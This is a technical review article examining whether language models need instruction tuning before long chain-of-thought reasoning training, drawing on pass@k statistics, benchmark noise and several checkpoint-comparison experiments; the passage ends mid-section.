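# Does Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Require Instruction Tuning First?

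## Base models, instruction tuning and the measurement of reliable reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before answering, often over thousands of tokens (the word fragments such models read and write). Developers make one by further training either a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruct model, which has also learned to do what a user asks. Researchers disagree about how much that choice matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Path-Lock Expert* that their training method needs a model that already follows instructions, because the version they built on a base model collapsed on hard competition problems. The best-known case on the other side is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone.

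Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models and from mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. The findings may not apply to larger closed models or to work that a program cannot grade.

### What each stage of training does

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. A network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers, and adjusts its weights to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model. When given an exam question, it may write an answer or another question, since both are plausible continuations and pretraining doesn't specifically reward answering and then stopping.

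Many developers now finish pretraining with mid-training on selected data rich in mathematics, code and question-answer text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this unusually well because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage. The model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion in mid-training. Mid-training raised its average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the mid-training mix. A "base model" may therefore already have been trained on many requests paired with responses, which makes any comparison between base and instruct starting points harder to interpret.

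Instruction tuning continues training a base model to predict the next token, now on requests paired with good responses. Developers wrap each exchange in a chat template, the fixed wording and special tokens that mark the user's question and the model's reply. The model learns to produce the expected kind of reply and then end it. Preference tuning, which often follows, takes two responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

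Reasoning SFT (supervised fine-tuning) uses the same procedure as the first part of instruction tuning, but the responses it trains on are long reasoning traces, usually from a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), trains a model without showing it examples of reasoning. The model samples several responses to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes the rewarded responses more likely. The model has to produce some correct answers on its own, because a correctness-only reward has nothing to reinforce on a problem where every sample fails. Researchers call it zero RL when they apply RLVR directly to a base model, and a cold start when they first give the model a short round of reasoning SFT.

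The usual order has shifted. Lambert and colleagues describe instruction tuning followed by preference tuning as the standard recipe of the early work, and they added RLVR at the end. Olmo 3 shows how far recipes have since moved around:

| Model | Stages after pretraining and any mid-training |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | instruction tuning, preference tuning, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | reasoning SFT, preference tuning, RLVR |
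| Olmo 3 Instruct | reasoning SFT, instruction tuning, preference tuning, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only |

In the Instruct row, reasoning training helped instruction tuning, the reverse of the hypothesized order. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate 7-billion-parameter instruct model with and without reasoning SFT beforehand. The version with it averaged 47.8 across ten benchmarks, against 44.5 for the version without it.

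A model labelled "instruct" may have had more than instruction tuning. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 6.7% after its supervised stage, 23.5% after preference tuning and 44.3% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If new reasoning training starts from the released model, a later success cannot be credited to instruction following alone, because the model has already been through all three stages.

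### Long chains of thought and the tests that score them

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) reserve "long" for traces that are longer than usual and in which the model tries several paths, returns to an earlier point when one goes wrong, and finds and repairs mistakes. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1,729 tokens per response from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, and 16,466 from the smaller Qwen3-4B in its thinking mode. A response that long has many more places to go wrong. It may also hit the token limit, in which case the evaluation software truncates it and normally marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was good up to that point.

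AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 competition problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, an older and mostly easier collection of competition mathematics. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA-Diamond as 198 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.

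### One answer or many

A language model generates each token by sampling at random from the probabilities it assigns, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and evaluators usually estimate it by averaging over several samples. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

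The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers and look for a correct one, but the result jumps about from draw to draw. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, instead draw more answers than they need, compute the following for each problem, and average over the problems:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

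Here n is the number of answers sampled for the problem, c is the number that are correct, and k is the number of attempts the metric allows, which cannot exceed n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n answers, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is correct.

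Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@1 as p and then computing pass@k as 1 − (1−p)^k gives a biased result. For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester draws two samples. There is a 25% chance that neither is correct, a 50% chance that one is, and a 25% chance that both are. The formula gives 0, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for an average of 62.5%, which is too low. The estimator above gives 0, 100% and 100%, for an average of 75%.

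Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Take a test of ten problems. Model A solves four of them every time and the other six never. Model B solves eight of them, but each only 20% of the time, and never solves the last two. Model A's pass@1 is 40%, and more attempts add nothing. Model B's pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. With k attempts its chance on each of the eight problems is 1 − 0.8^k, which gives:

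| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 2 | 40% | 29% |
| 4 | 40% | 47% |
| 16 | 40% | 78% |

Model A is better for a user who asks each question only once. Model B can solve twice as many problems, and if training could make it consistent on those eight, it would score 80%. Results like these underlie the idea that base models can already reason but need instruction tuning to do so reliably. However, they do not show why Model B fails four times in five. It might choose a bad approach, make algebra mistakes, or find the answer and then keep generating text until it reaches the token limit. Instruction tuning looks well suited to fixing the last problem, but it is much less clear that it would fix the algebra mistakes.

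Coverage also overstates a model's practical performance, since somebody has to pick out the correct answer. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, solved 37.7% of Chen and colleagues' programming problems with one sample and 77.5% when test programs selected from 100 samples. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and use pass@k only to probe which problems a model can solve at all.

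Even for that purpose, pass@k is imperfect, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, because in mathematics a wrong argument can produce the right number, and more attempts make this more likely. How much this matters depends on the test. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-way multiple-choice question include the right option 99% of the time, so pass@16 on GPQA-Diamond is almost uninformative. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, so guessing becomes a serious concern only when k is in the hundreds.

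Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model samples less likely tokens. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a study that reports both scores at one temperature may understate one of them.

### How noisy the scores are

Thirty problems are a small sample of those the examiners might have set. For a model that gets half of such problems right, the standard error from the choice of problems is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 30, or about 9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 68%. The same formula gives a standard error of 3.6 points for GPQA-Diamond and 2.2 for MATH500. Strictly, the formula applies to one attempt per problem, or to a model like A that solves each problem always or never. For a model like B, averaging over many attempts reduces the error but doesn't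 eliminate it.

Sampling each of 30 problems 64 times gives 1,920 answers, but answers to the same problem are related, so treating all 1,920 as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for scores that come in related groups. The remedy for repeated answers, as *GYROval* (2026) restates it, is to average each problem's samples first and then compute the standard error across those averages. Comparisons between two models are usually more precise than the 9-point standard error suggests, provided both models attempt the same problems, because a hard set lowers both scores and part of the error cancels.

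Random sampling also adds noise to the scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested nine small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds each. (A seed fixes the random draws, so a new seed amounts to a fresh run.) They report standard deviations in pass@1 of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the most variation on two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. One extra AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. Averaging reduces this noise. Ettinger and colleagues, who average 32 samples per AIME problem, found a standard deviation of only about half a point between repeated evaluations.

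Evaluation settings also affected scores. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, changing the temperature shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computer clusters shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Lower token limits reduced accuracy by truncating responses. Instruct models did worse without the chat template, whereas some base models may do better without one. A study that uses the same prompt format for both kinds of model may therefore underestimate how well one of them reasons.

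Under uniform conditions several published gains disappeared. Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had reported large improvements from reinforcement learning, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 against 28.7% for the model it started from. The same re-evaluation includes some base and instruct pairs, with each score an average over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
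|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B (zero RL from the base) | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

In the mathematics-specialised pair, the base model scores higher on AIME 2024 and the instruct model scores higher on AIME 2025, but each gap is at most one and a half problems. The instruct model leads by 18.6 points on MATH500, far more than noise would explain. In the general-purpose pair, the instruct model leads on all three tests, but a model trained from the same base with RLVR and without instruction tuning beats it on all three. This result counts against the strongest version of the claim that instruction tuning must come first, although most of the other zero-RL models in the re-evaluation did not beat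 their instruct counterparts so consistently.

### Four readings of the claim

"Long reasoning requires instruction tuning first" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them can leave another untouched.

If instruction tuning is strictly required, no base model can acquire reliable long chain-of-thought reasoning without it. One sound counterexample would refute this claim, but even a hundred failures by base models would not prove it, because a poor training recipe might explain each one.

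A more cautious version of the claim limits the requirement to small models or small training budgets. Perhaps a model with 4 billion parameters and a few tens of thousands of training examples cannot learn to answer questions and to reason at length at the same time, while a larger model or a longer run can. Testing this means varying model size and training budget with everything else fixed, because a failure at one small size is equally consistent with this version and the strict one. Ettinger and colleagues remark that supervised training on reasoning traces especially helps smaller models, but this concerns reasoning SFT and is not direct evidence about a general instruction stage before it.

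Another possibility is that instruction tuning is helpful but replaceable. It may help a model reason reliably sooner, while mid-training data, more reasoning SFT or longer RLVR could produce the same result. Yeo and colleagues conclude something similar about supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which they call "not strictly necessary" but say makes training simpler and more efficient. On this view, experiments should measure how much training a model needs with and without instruction tuning. Stopping both runs after the same number of steps can make a model that is only slower to learn appear unable to.

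The last interpretation is that reliable reasoning requires only part of what instruction tuning teaches, such as putting the final answer where the grading program reads it, or stopping once the answer is given. Yue and colleagues observed that base models prompted without worked examples often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses, but also produce correct, properly formatted ones if sampled enough. If base models lack only these habits, a few examples in the prompt or brief training on format should close most of the gap with instruction-tuned models; if the gap remains, they lack something more fundamental.

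All four depend on what counts as instruction tuning, and reasoning SFT is itself training on requests and responses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model went straight from the base model to reasoning SFT and scored 69.6% on AIME 2024 after that stage. If instruction tuning means a separate, general-purpose stage beforehand, this result is a counterexample to the strict reading. If it means any training on requests with responses, the model arguably got its instruction tuning and reasoning training together. There is some support for this view, since the reasoning data included instruction-following and chat prompts, and the model then scored 77.9% on IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions. A further stage of instruction tuning, for Olmo 3 Instruct, raised that score only to 81.7%. But under the broad definition, reasoning SFT can never be evidence against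 the claim, because it always counts as instruction tuning. Only zero RL could then test the claim, and only from a base model whose mid-training had not already included instruction data.

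## Comparisons that swap the starting checkpoint

The most direct test of the claim is to give a base model and an instruct model the same reasoning training and compare the results. Several research groups have done roughly this, usually as a side experiment in a paper about something else, and in the two clearest cases the base model did much worse. The gap is harder to interpret, because released instruct models have often had other post-training besides instruction tuning.

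### The Path-Lock Expert experiment

Wang and colleagues developed Path-Lock Expert to better separate the two modes of hybrid-thinking models. A control token in the prompt selects either a long chain of thought or a short, direct answer, but in practice the modes overlap. On AIME 2024, responses from Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter hybrid model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 4,636 tokens in direct mode and used words like "wait" and "hmm" about 2.5 times each.

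The researchers suspected that the two modes interfered with each other because they shared the same weights. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at each position. Path-Lock Expert keeps one set of attention weights but gives every layer two sets of feed-forward weights, called experts, one for thinking and one for direct answers. The control token determines which expert every layer uses for the whole response. In training, a thinking example updates the thinking experts and the shared weights but not the direct-answer experts. Both experts begin as copies of the original feed-forward weights, so both start with the abilities of the starting checkpoint.

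The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 54,000 examples. Half are long reasoning traces from the Superior-Reasoning dataset, and half are direct answers to the same problems from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Wang and colleagues kept only the direct answers that were correct, reasonably short and free of words like "wait". The method worked as intended on Qwen3-4B, raising direct-mode accuracy on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 40.0% and reducing stray uses of "wait" from 2.54 per response to 0.39.

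They then repeated the training from other checkpoints with the same data and settings. These are the results in thinking mode:

| Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Tokens per AIME response after | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | – | 20.0% | 16,384 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (hybrid) | 61.7% | 60.0% | 31,733 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3% | 50.0% | 11,851 | 90.4% |
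| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 32.0% | 13,809 | 86.4% |

The model that started from the base checkpoint nearly matched the one that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH500 but scored 30 points lower on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues write that it often passed the token limit without reaching a solution. They infer that their method needs a starting model with "basic instruction-following and logical structuring capabilities". They report average accuracy but not pass@k, so we can't tell whether many samples from this model would have included a correct answer.

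### What else could explain the collapse

The scores before training weaken that inference considerably. Qwen3-4B went from 61.7% to 60.0%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.3% to 50.0%. Both could already solve AIME problems before training on the 54,000 examples, so at best the training preserved an ability they had gained from earlier post-training, whereas the base model had to acquire it. Despite its name, Qwen3-4B-Instruct has almost certainly had a great deal of training in mathematical reasoning as well as instruction tuning, because the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues describe as purely instruction-tuned, scored 6.7% before training.

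That makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the fairer comparison, since it did learn from the new data: its score rose from 6.7% to 32.0%. It finished 12 points ahead of the base model on AIME 2024, a gap of fewer than four problems. This is weak evidence, because the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, or somewhat less since both models attempted the same problems. On MATH500, the base model was ahead by 3.6 points. The two models also differ in size, Qwen generation, and pretraining.

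Another instruct model did worse still. Wang and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 6.0% on AIME 2024 beforehand and 18.0% in thinking mode afterwards. If Qwen3-4B-Base had mainly lacked the ability to follow instructions, an instruct model with twice as many parameters should have beaten its 20.0%. Llama had presumably learned less mathematics in pretraining. Whatever the reason, instruction tuning was not enough to produce reliable long reasoning with this method.

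Training two sets of experts at once didn't cause the base model's low score, and neither did the need to learn direct answers alongside long ones. A think-only specialist, trained as a control from the same base on thinking examples alone, scored 22.0% on AIME 2024. Path-Lock Expert scored 21.3% in the same comparison, a difference of a fifth of one problem.

The choice of data mattered far more. Wang and colleagues also trained each checkpoint on OpenR1, a dataset with easier problems and shorter traces, and the collapse on AIME 2024 disappeared. The model trained from the base checkpoint scored 50.0%. Those trained from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct both scored 52.0%, and the one trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.0%. If a base model needed instruction tuning before it could learn to reason at length, it should have failed with both datasets.

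Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset's difficulty has to suit the starting model's ability. That explanation fits the base model's AIME scores better than a lack of instruction following does. It fits the MATH500 scores less well, because the base model did worse with OpenR1 (80.0%) than with Superior-Reasoning (90.0%). The amount of OpenR1 data may also have differed between checkpoints, since Qwen3-4B trained on a 20,000-example version when the 140,000-example version was unavailable.

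### A model that does not stop

The response lengths suggest a more specific problem, which is that the model trained from the base checkpoint did not stop on its own. With both datasets, it averaged exactly 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024. That is a common token limit, and an average can equal the limit only if every response reaches it. Half of the responses with OpenR1 were still counted as correct, so the grading program must have found an answer in them before the cutoff.

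The pattern is clearer in direct mode. After training on Superior-Reasoning, the other three models averaged between 309 and 677 tokens per direct answer on MATH500. The model trained from the base checkpoint averaged 16,224 tokens and still got 74.0% right, within a point of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A direct answer to a MATH500 problem doesn't need 16,000 tokens, so the model most likely answered and then kept generating text.

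This could be because the model hasn't learned when to stop, which is something instruction tuning teaches, or because of a configuration fault. The base and chat versions of a model often use different tokens to mark the end of a response, and if the software checks for the wrong one, the model will keep generating text after its response has ended. Either problem would take much less than a full instruction-tuning stage to fix.

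Different token limits also complicate the comparison. The hybrid model averaged 31,733 tokens on AIME 2024 after training on Superior-Reasoning, so its limit must have been nearly twice that of the model trained from the base, or higher. A higher limit alone doesn't seem to help, though. In the comparison with the think-only specialist, both models trained from the base averaged more than 27,000 tokens and still scored about 22%. So the base model trained on Superior-Reasoning probably scored low on AIME because it couldn't solve the problems, and its failure to stop was probably a separate fault.

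Instruction tuning didn't guarantee usable answers. After training on OpenR1, the model that started from the base checkpoint scored 8.0% on GPQA-Diamond in thinking mode, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. This suggests that the grader couldn't extract an answer from most responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored even lower after the same training, at 6.0%. Its responses averaged only 1,821 tokens, so truncation is an unlikely cause. The same model scored 40.0% in direct mode, so it seems to have stopped giving usable answers only in thinking mode.

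All of these numbers should be treated with some caution. After training on Superior-Reasoning, the base model scored 94.44% and 88.89% on MMLU-STEM, a large multiple-choice science test. These scores are exactly 17 and 16 out of 18, so some of the comparisons may use only a small subset of the questions. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 40.0% on AIME 2024 in the main results, but 32.0% or 36.0% in the checkpoint comparisons, depending on the dataset. One table also labels a run as Qwen3-4B-Base, which would suggest that the base model had not collapsed, but the run's scores, including 60.0% on AIME 2024, match those of the hybrid model.

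### Reinforcement learning from a base checkpoint

Format errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the rewards depend on the model's own output. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn word problems, such as how many of each car part a factory should make, into programs that find the best solution. The model has up to eight turns to write Python code, read what the program returns, revise, and give its final answer.

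A final program that produces the known optimum earns 1 point. The model earns another 0.2 if the grader can extract code from the answer in the required format, and 0.1 if the response contains the tags that surround the program's output. So a correct program earns at least 1.2 points in the required format, but at most 0.1 otherwise.

The method worked well from post-trained checkpoints. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct the tools, it averaged 36.3% across eight benchmarks without training and 69.7% after training. Qwen3-8B went from 23.0% without training to 67.7%. When they started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward began to fall after about 60 training steps and the run collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the model's trouble following the output format, and conclude that a base model first needs supervised fine-tuning to establish "basic format-following capabilities".

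Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base share their size and pretraining, so they are better matched than the base model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the Path-Lock Expert study. The comparison is still confounded because Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model and started the training with far more than good formatting. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, measured its accuracy on AIME 2024 at 76.7%.

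Still, format is a plausible cause of the collapse. For each problem, the training algorithm compares eight attempts by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the grader can't extract code from any of the eight, their rewards can differ only by the 0.1 for tags, so the update doesn't depend on whether the programs were any good. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was weak at the task too, and about two-thirds of its failures before training came from code that wouldn't run, but it could produce some valid answers for training to build on.

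Lu and colleagues tested their proposed remedy, SFT before reinforcement learning, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct rather than on the model that needed it. It made little difference there, with scores of 69.6% with SFT and 70.4% without. A run from Qwen3-8B-Base with a few hundred examples of the format, or with a simpler format, would have been more informative. The task also differs from long mathematical reasoning because the model can run code and correct itself between turns. Zero RL has succeeded on mathematics from other base models, so the PEARL result is best read as evidence about a demanding output format.

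Some training methods depend on a different skill in the starting model, the ability to use written advice. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) supplements the usual right-or-wrong reward with comments on each attempt, such as a compiler's error message or a critique. The same network serves as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem, while the teacher is also given the comment and assigns its own probabilities to every token of the student's attempt.

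Training alternates between two updates. The first trains the teacher, which is given the comments as input, to assign higher probability to successful attempts and lower probability to failed ones. The second moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. Earlier methods of this kind used only the second update and relied on the model's existing ability to interpret comments.

On science questions and programming, the new two-step method beat plain reinforcement learning. From a base model, the order reversed, and reinforcement learning with only the right-or-wrong signal did best. The two-step method delayed but did not prevent the training collapse that Li and colleagues describe as typical of self-distillation in this setting. Since the methods started from the same weights, a base model may be unable to use written feedback and still learn from a bare reward. How much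 instruction following it needs therefore depends partly on the training method. However, Li and colleagues report the same reversed order in a separate test on hard mathematics, so the base model's inexperience with instructions may not be the whole reason.

A small amount of supervised training may be enough to get a base model started. In *Socratic-Zero*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used base models as the problem solvers and first gave them brief SFT on 1,500 hard mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Qwen3-8B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.9% before this step to 35.9% after it, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 5.1% to 9.3%.

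The main training then ran in a loop. The model attempted each problem eight times, and preference tuning favoured its correct solutions over its wrong ones. If all eight attempts failed, a reference solution was used as the correct one, so the model could still learn from that problem. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then wrote new problems aimed at the smaller model's mistakes. The average reached 56.1%. The same recipe took Qwen3-14B-Base to 60.3% and GLM4-9B-base, from another model family, to 52.3%.

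None of these models went through a general instruction-tuning stage beforehand. If that is what instruction tuning means, this result counts against the strict version of the claim. The initial SFT used only about a thirty-sixth as many examples as Path-Lock Expert, but they were worked mathematics, so they could have taught the model some mathematics as well as how to set out an answer. The reference solutions and tailored problems in the main loop also gave the models much more help than plain RLVR does.

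### When earlier post-training gets in the way

Starting from a more heavily trained checkpoint can also be a handicap. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 answers to programming-contest problems written by GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 18.8% to 8.7% on OJBench and from 55.1% to 41.3% on one version of LiveCodeBench. Its score on AIME 2024, which the new data did not target, hardly changed.

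Huang and colleagues blame a clash of styles. A reasoning trace contains steps that solve the problem, such as equations and code, and connecting phrases that reflect the writer's style, such as "Okay, let's see". Next-token training weights both equally. They say that learning the teacher's style is "generally harmless" for a base model. But a reasoning model already has a settled style from its own post-training, and they argue that making it adopt another interferes with learning the problem-solving steps.

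In their alternative, TESSY, Qwen3-8B writes the connecting phrases in the training examples and GPT-OSS-120B writes the substantive steps. Each model generates up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where that model's part should end. Training on these mixed traces raised Qwen3-8B to 25.4% on OJBench and 62.9% on LiveCodeBench, well above its starting scores.

This is good evidence that style matters, since the stronger model supplied the key steps in both datasets. But style can't account for all the damage. In another condition, Qwen3-8B wrote the whole response itself after seeing a reference answer from the teacher, and its OJBench score still fell, to 14.2%.

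The fall of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.3% to 50.0% in the Path-Lock Expert study may be a case of the same problem. If so, a checkpoint swap combines two opposing effects, because earlier post-training gives the model a head start but also leaves habits that new reasoning data can disrupt. Final scores show only the sum of these effects, so an instruct checkpoint can look like a better place to learn reasoning even when it has learned nothing new and lost some of what it had.

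### How to isolate instruction tuning

Swaps between released checkpoints are more informative when the base model succeeds than when it fails. If it catches up with a model that has had instruction tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training, none of those stages was necessary for that result. The base model's 50.0% with OpenR1, against 52.0% for its post-trained relatives, is an example, provided the scores hold up on more problems. If the base model falls behind, any of the stages could be responsible. Huang and colleagues point out that developers of open reasoning models seldom disclose their post-training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which.

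A cleaner experiment would make its own instruct checkpoint instead of downloading one. Researchers would take several copies of one base model, give each a different short treatment, and then put all of them through identical reasoning training:

| Treatment before reasoning training | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| General instruction tuning without mathematics, science or long reasoning traces | Practice in doing what a request asks |
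| The same responses as plain text, without the requests | The same content, but no practice with requests |
| A few hundred short examples of answer format | Where to put the answer and when to stop |

If the instruction-tuned copy clearly outperformed the others at every amount of reasoning data, instruction following itself would be the likely cause. A tie with the plain-text copy would suggest that the benefit came from extra training on good writing. If the format examples worked just as well, the base model had lacked only a few habits. If the untreated copy caught up as the reasoning data increased, instruction tuning would have saved some training without being necessary. Repeating the experiment at two or more model sizes would test whether the requirement applies only to small models.

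Researchers would need to choose the base model carefully, because many recent ones include instruction data in their mid-training. They could use an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before that stage, but it might fail simply because it is weaker at mathematics. Repeating mid-training without the instruction data would be better.

Researchers should test every copy with the same token limit, high enough that few responses reach it, and stop generation at the end marker that copy learned. They should record pass@1 and pass@k before and after reasoning training, along with the share of truncated responses and the accuracy of those that finish. They also need more than the 30 problems of a single AIME. With 300 comparable problems, the standard error on a gap like the one between Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would fall from about 11 points to 3.5. Each treatment would also need several training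 runs, since a single run can go wrong by chance.

None of the studies above used this design, although many university groups could afford the fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, and Huang and colleagues used 32. Repeating mid-training would cost much more.

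## Repeated sampling from base models

Comparing released checkpoints can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the rest of an instruct model's post-training. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling many answers from the base model without further training. If it sometimes solves hard problems, pretraining has already supplied some of the reasoning. The claim that instruction tuning must come first then narrows to the claim that instruction tuning makes those occasional successes regular.

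High coverage, or pass@k, is weaker evidence than it sounds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a formula for expected pass@k. Under this formula, a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, and one success is enough for the problem to count as covered.

### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that base models already contain the reasoning that RLVR appears to teach. They compared four base models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained from them by zero RL. The training problems came from MATH and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and the reward depended only on the final answer. They also included two stronger zero-RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They tested the models on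 six mathematics benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem with no worked examples in the prompt.

The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even Oat-Zero and DAPO, which led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1, fell behind with more attempts.

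Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly concentrates probability on reasoning paths the base model already had. On Minerva, training raised the success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also measured the responses' perplexity under the base model, which is lower for text to which that model assigns higher probability. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own more probable responses. This test used only two problems, so its result is suggestive at best.

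If this reading is right, base models can already reason, at least occasionally, which supports half of the precondition claim. But the SimpleRL-Zoo models became more reliable through reinforcement learning alone, without instruction tuning, which undermines the other half. Reinforcement learning still did not make models reliable on many problems that base models could solve with repeated sampling. When Yue and colleagues ran six reinforcement learning algorithms themselves, every one left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Instruction tuning might have closed some of that gap, but they did not test it.

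The crossover is less certain than it looks in the plots. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead puts a single confidence band around the whole difference curve and accepts a crossover only if the band is above zero at some small k and below zero at some larger one. On a new mixture of 1,000 problems, all four SimpleRL-Zoo models appeared to fall behind their base models after 25 to 74 attempts. Only the Qwen2.5-7B version met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a point, and it no longer did so after correction for the number of tests.

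A larger experiment did find a very small loss of coverage. Yang trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four separate runs of GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt against the average for the same problem. Yang then tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, although only one crossover met the full criterion. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, or at most 0.6 percentage points. One had gained 23 percentage points at k = 1. A copy of the base model trained instead by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

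Truncation can also create or hide a crossover. The smallest base model in Yang's comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hit an 8,000-token limit in 78% of its responses. Two zero-RL versions of it hit the limit in only 2% and 3%, so they learned to stop without instruction tuning, and they outperformed it at every k up to 128. The Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters hit the same limit in less than 2% of responses, so failure to stop is not a general property of base models.

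Where reinforcement learning did reduce coverage, Yang traced the loss to the 2% or 3% of problems on which the trained model settled on a wrong answer. One starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, 14 times in 128. After RLVR, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Over 99% of the responses to the lost problems ended normally with a properly formatted answer, so better formatting would not have prevented the loss. However, that starting model had already undergone reasoning SFT, so we can't infer from its clean formatting how a base model would fail.

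### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All of these comparisons count final answers, whatever the reasoning behind them. With enough attempts, even blind guessing produces high coverage:

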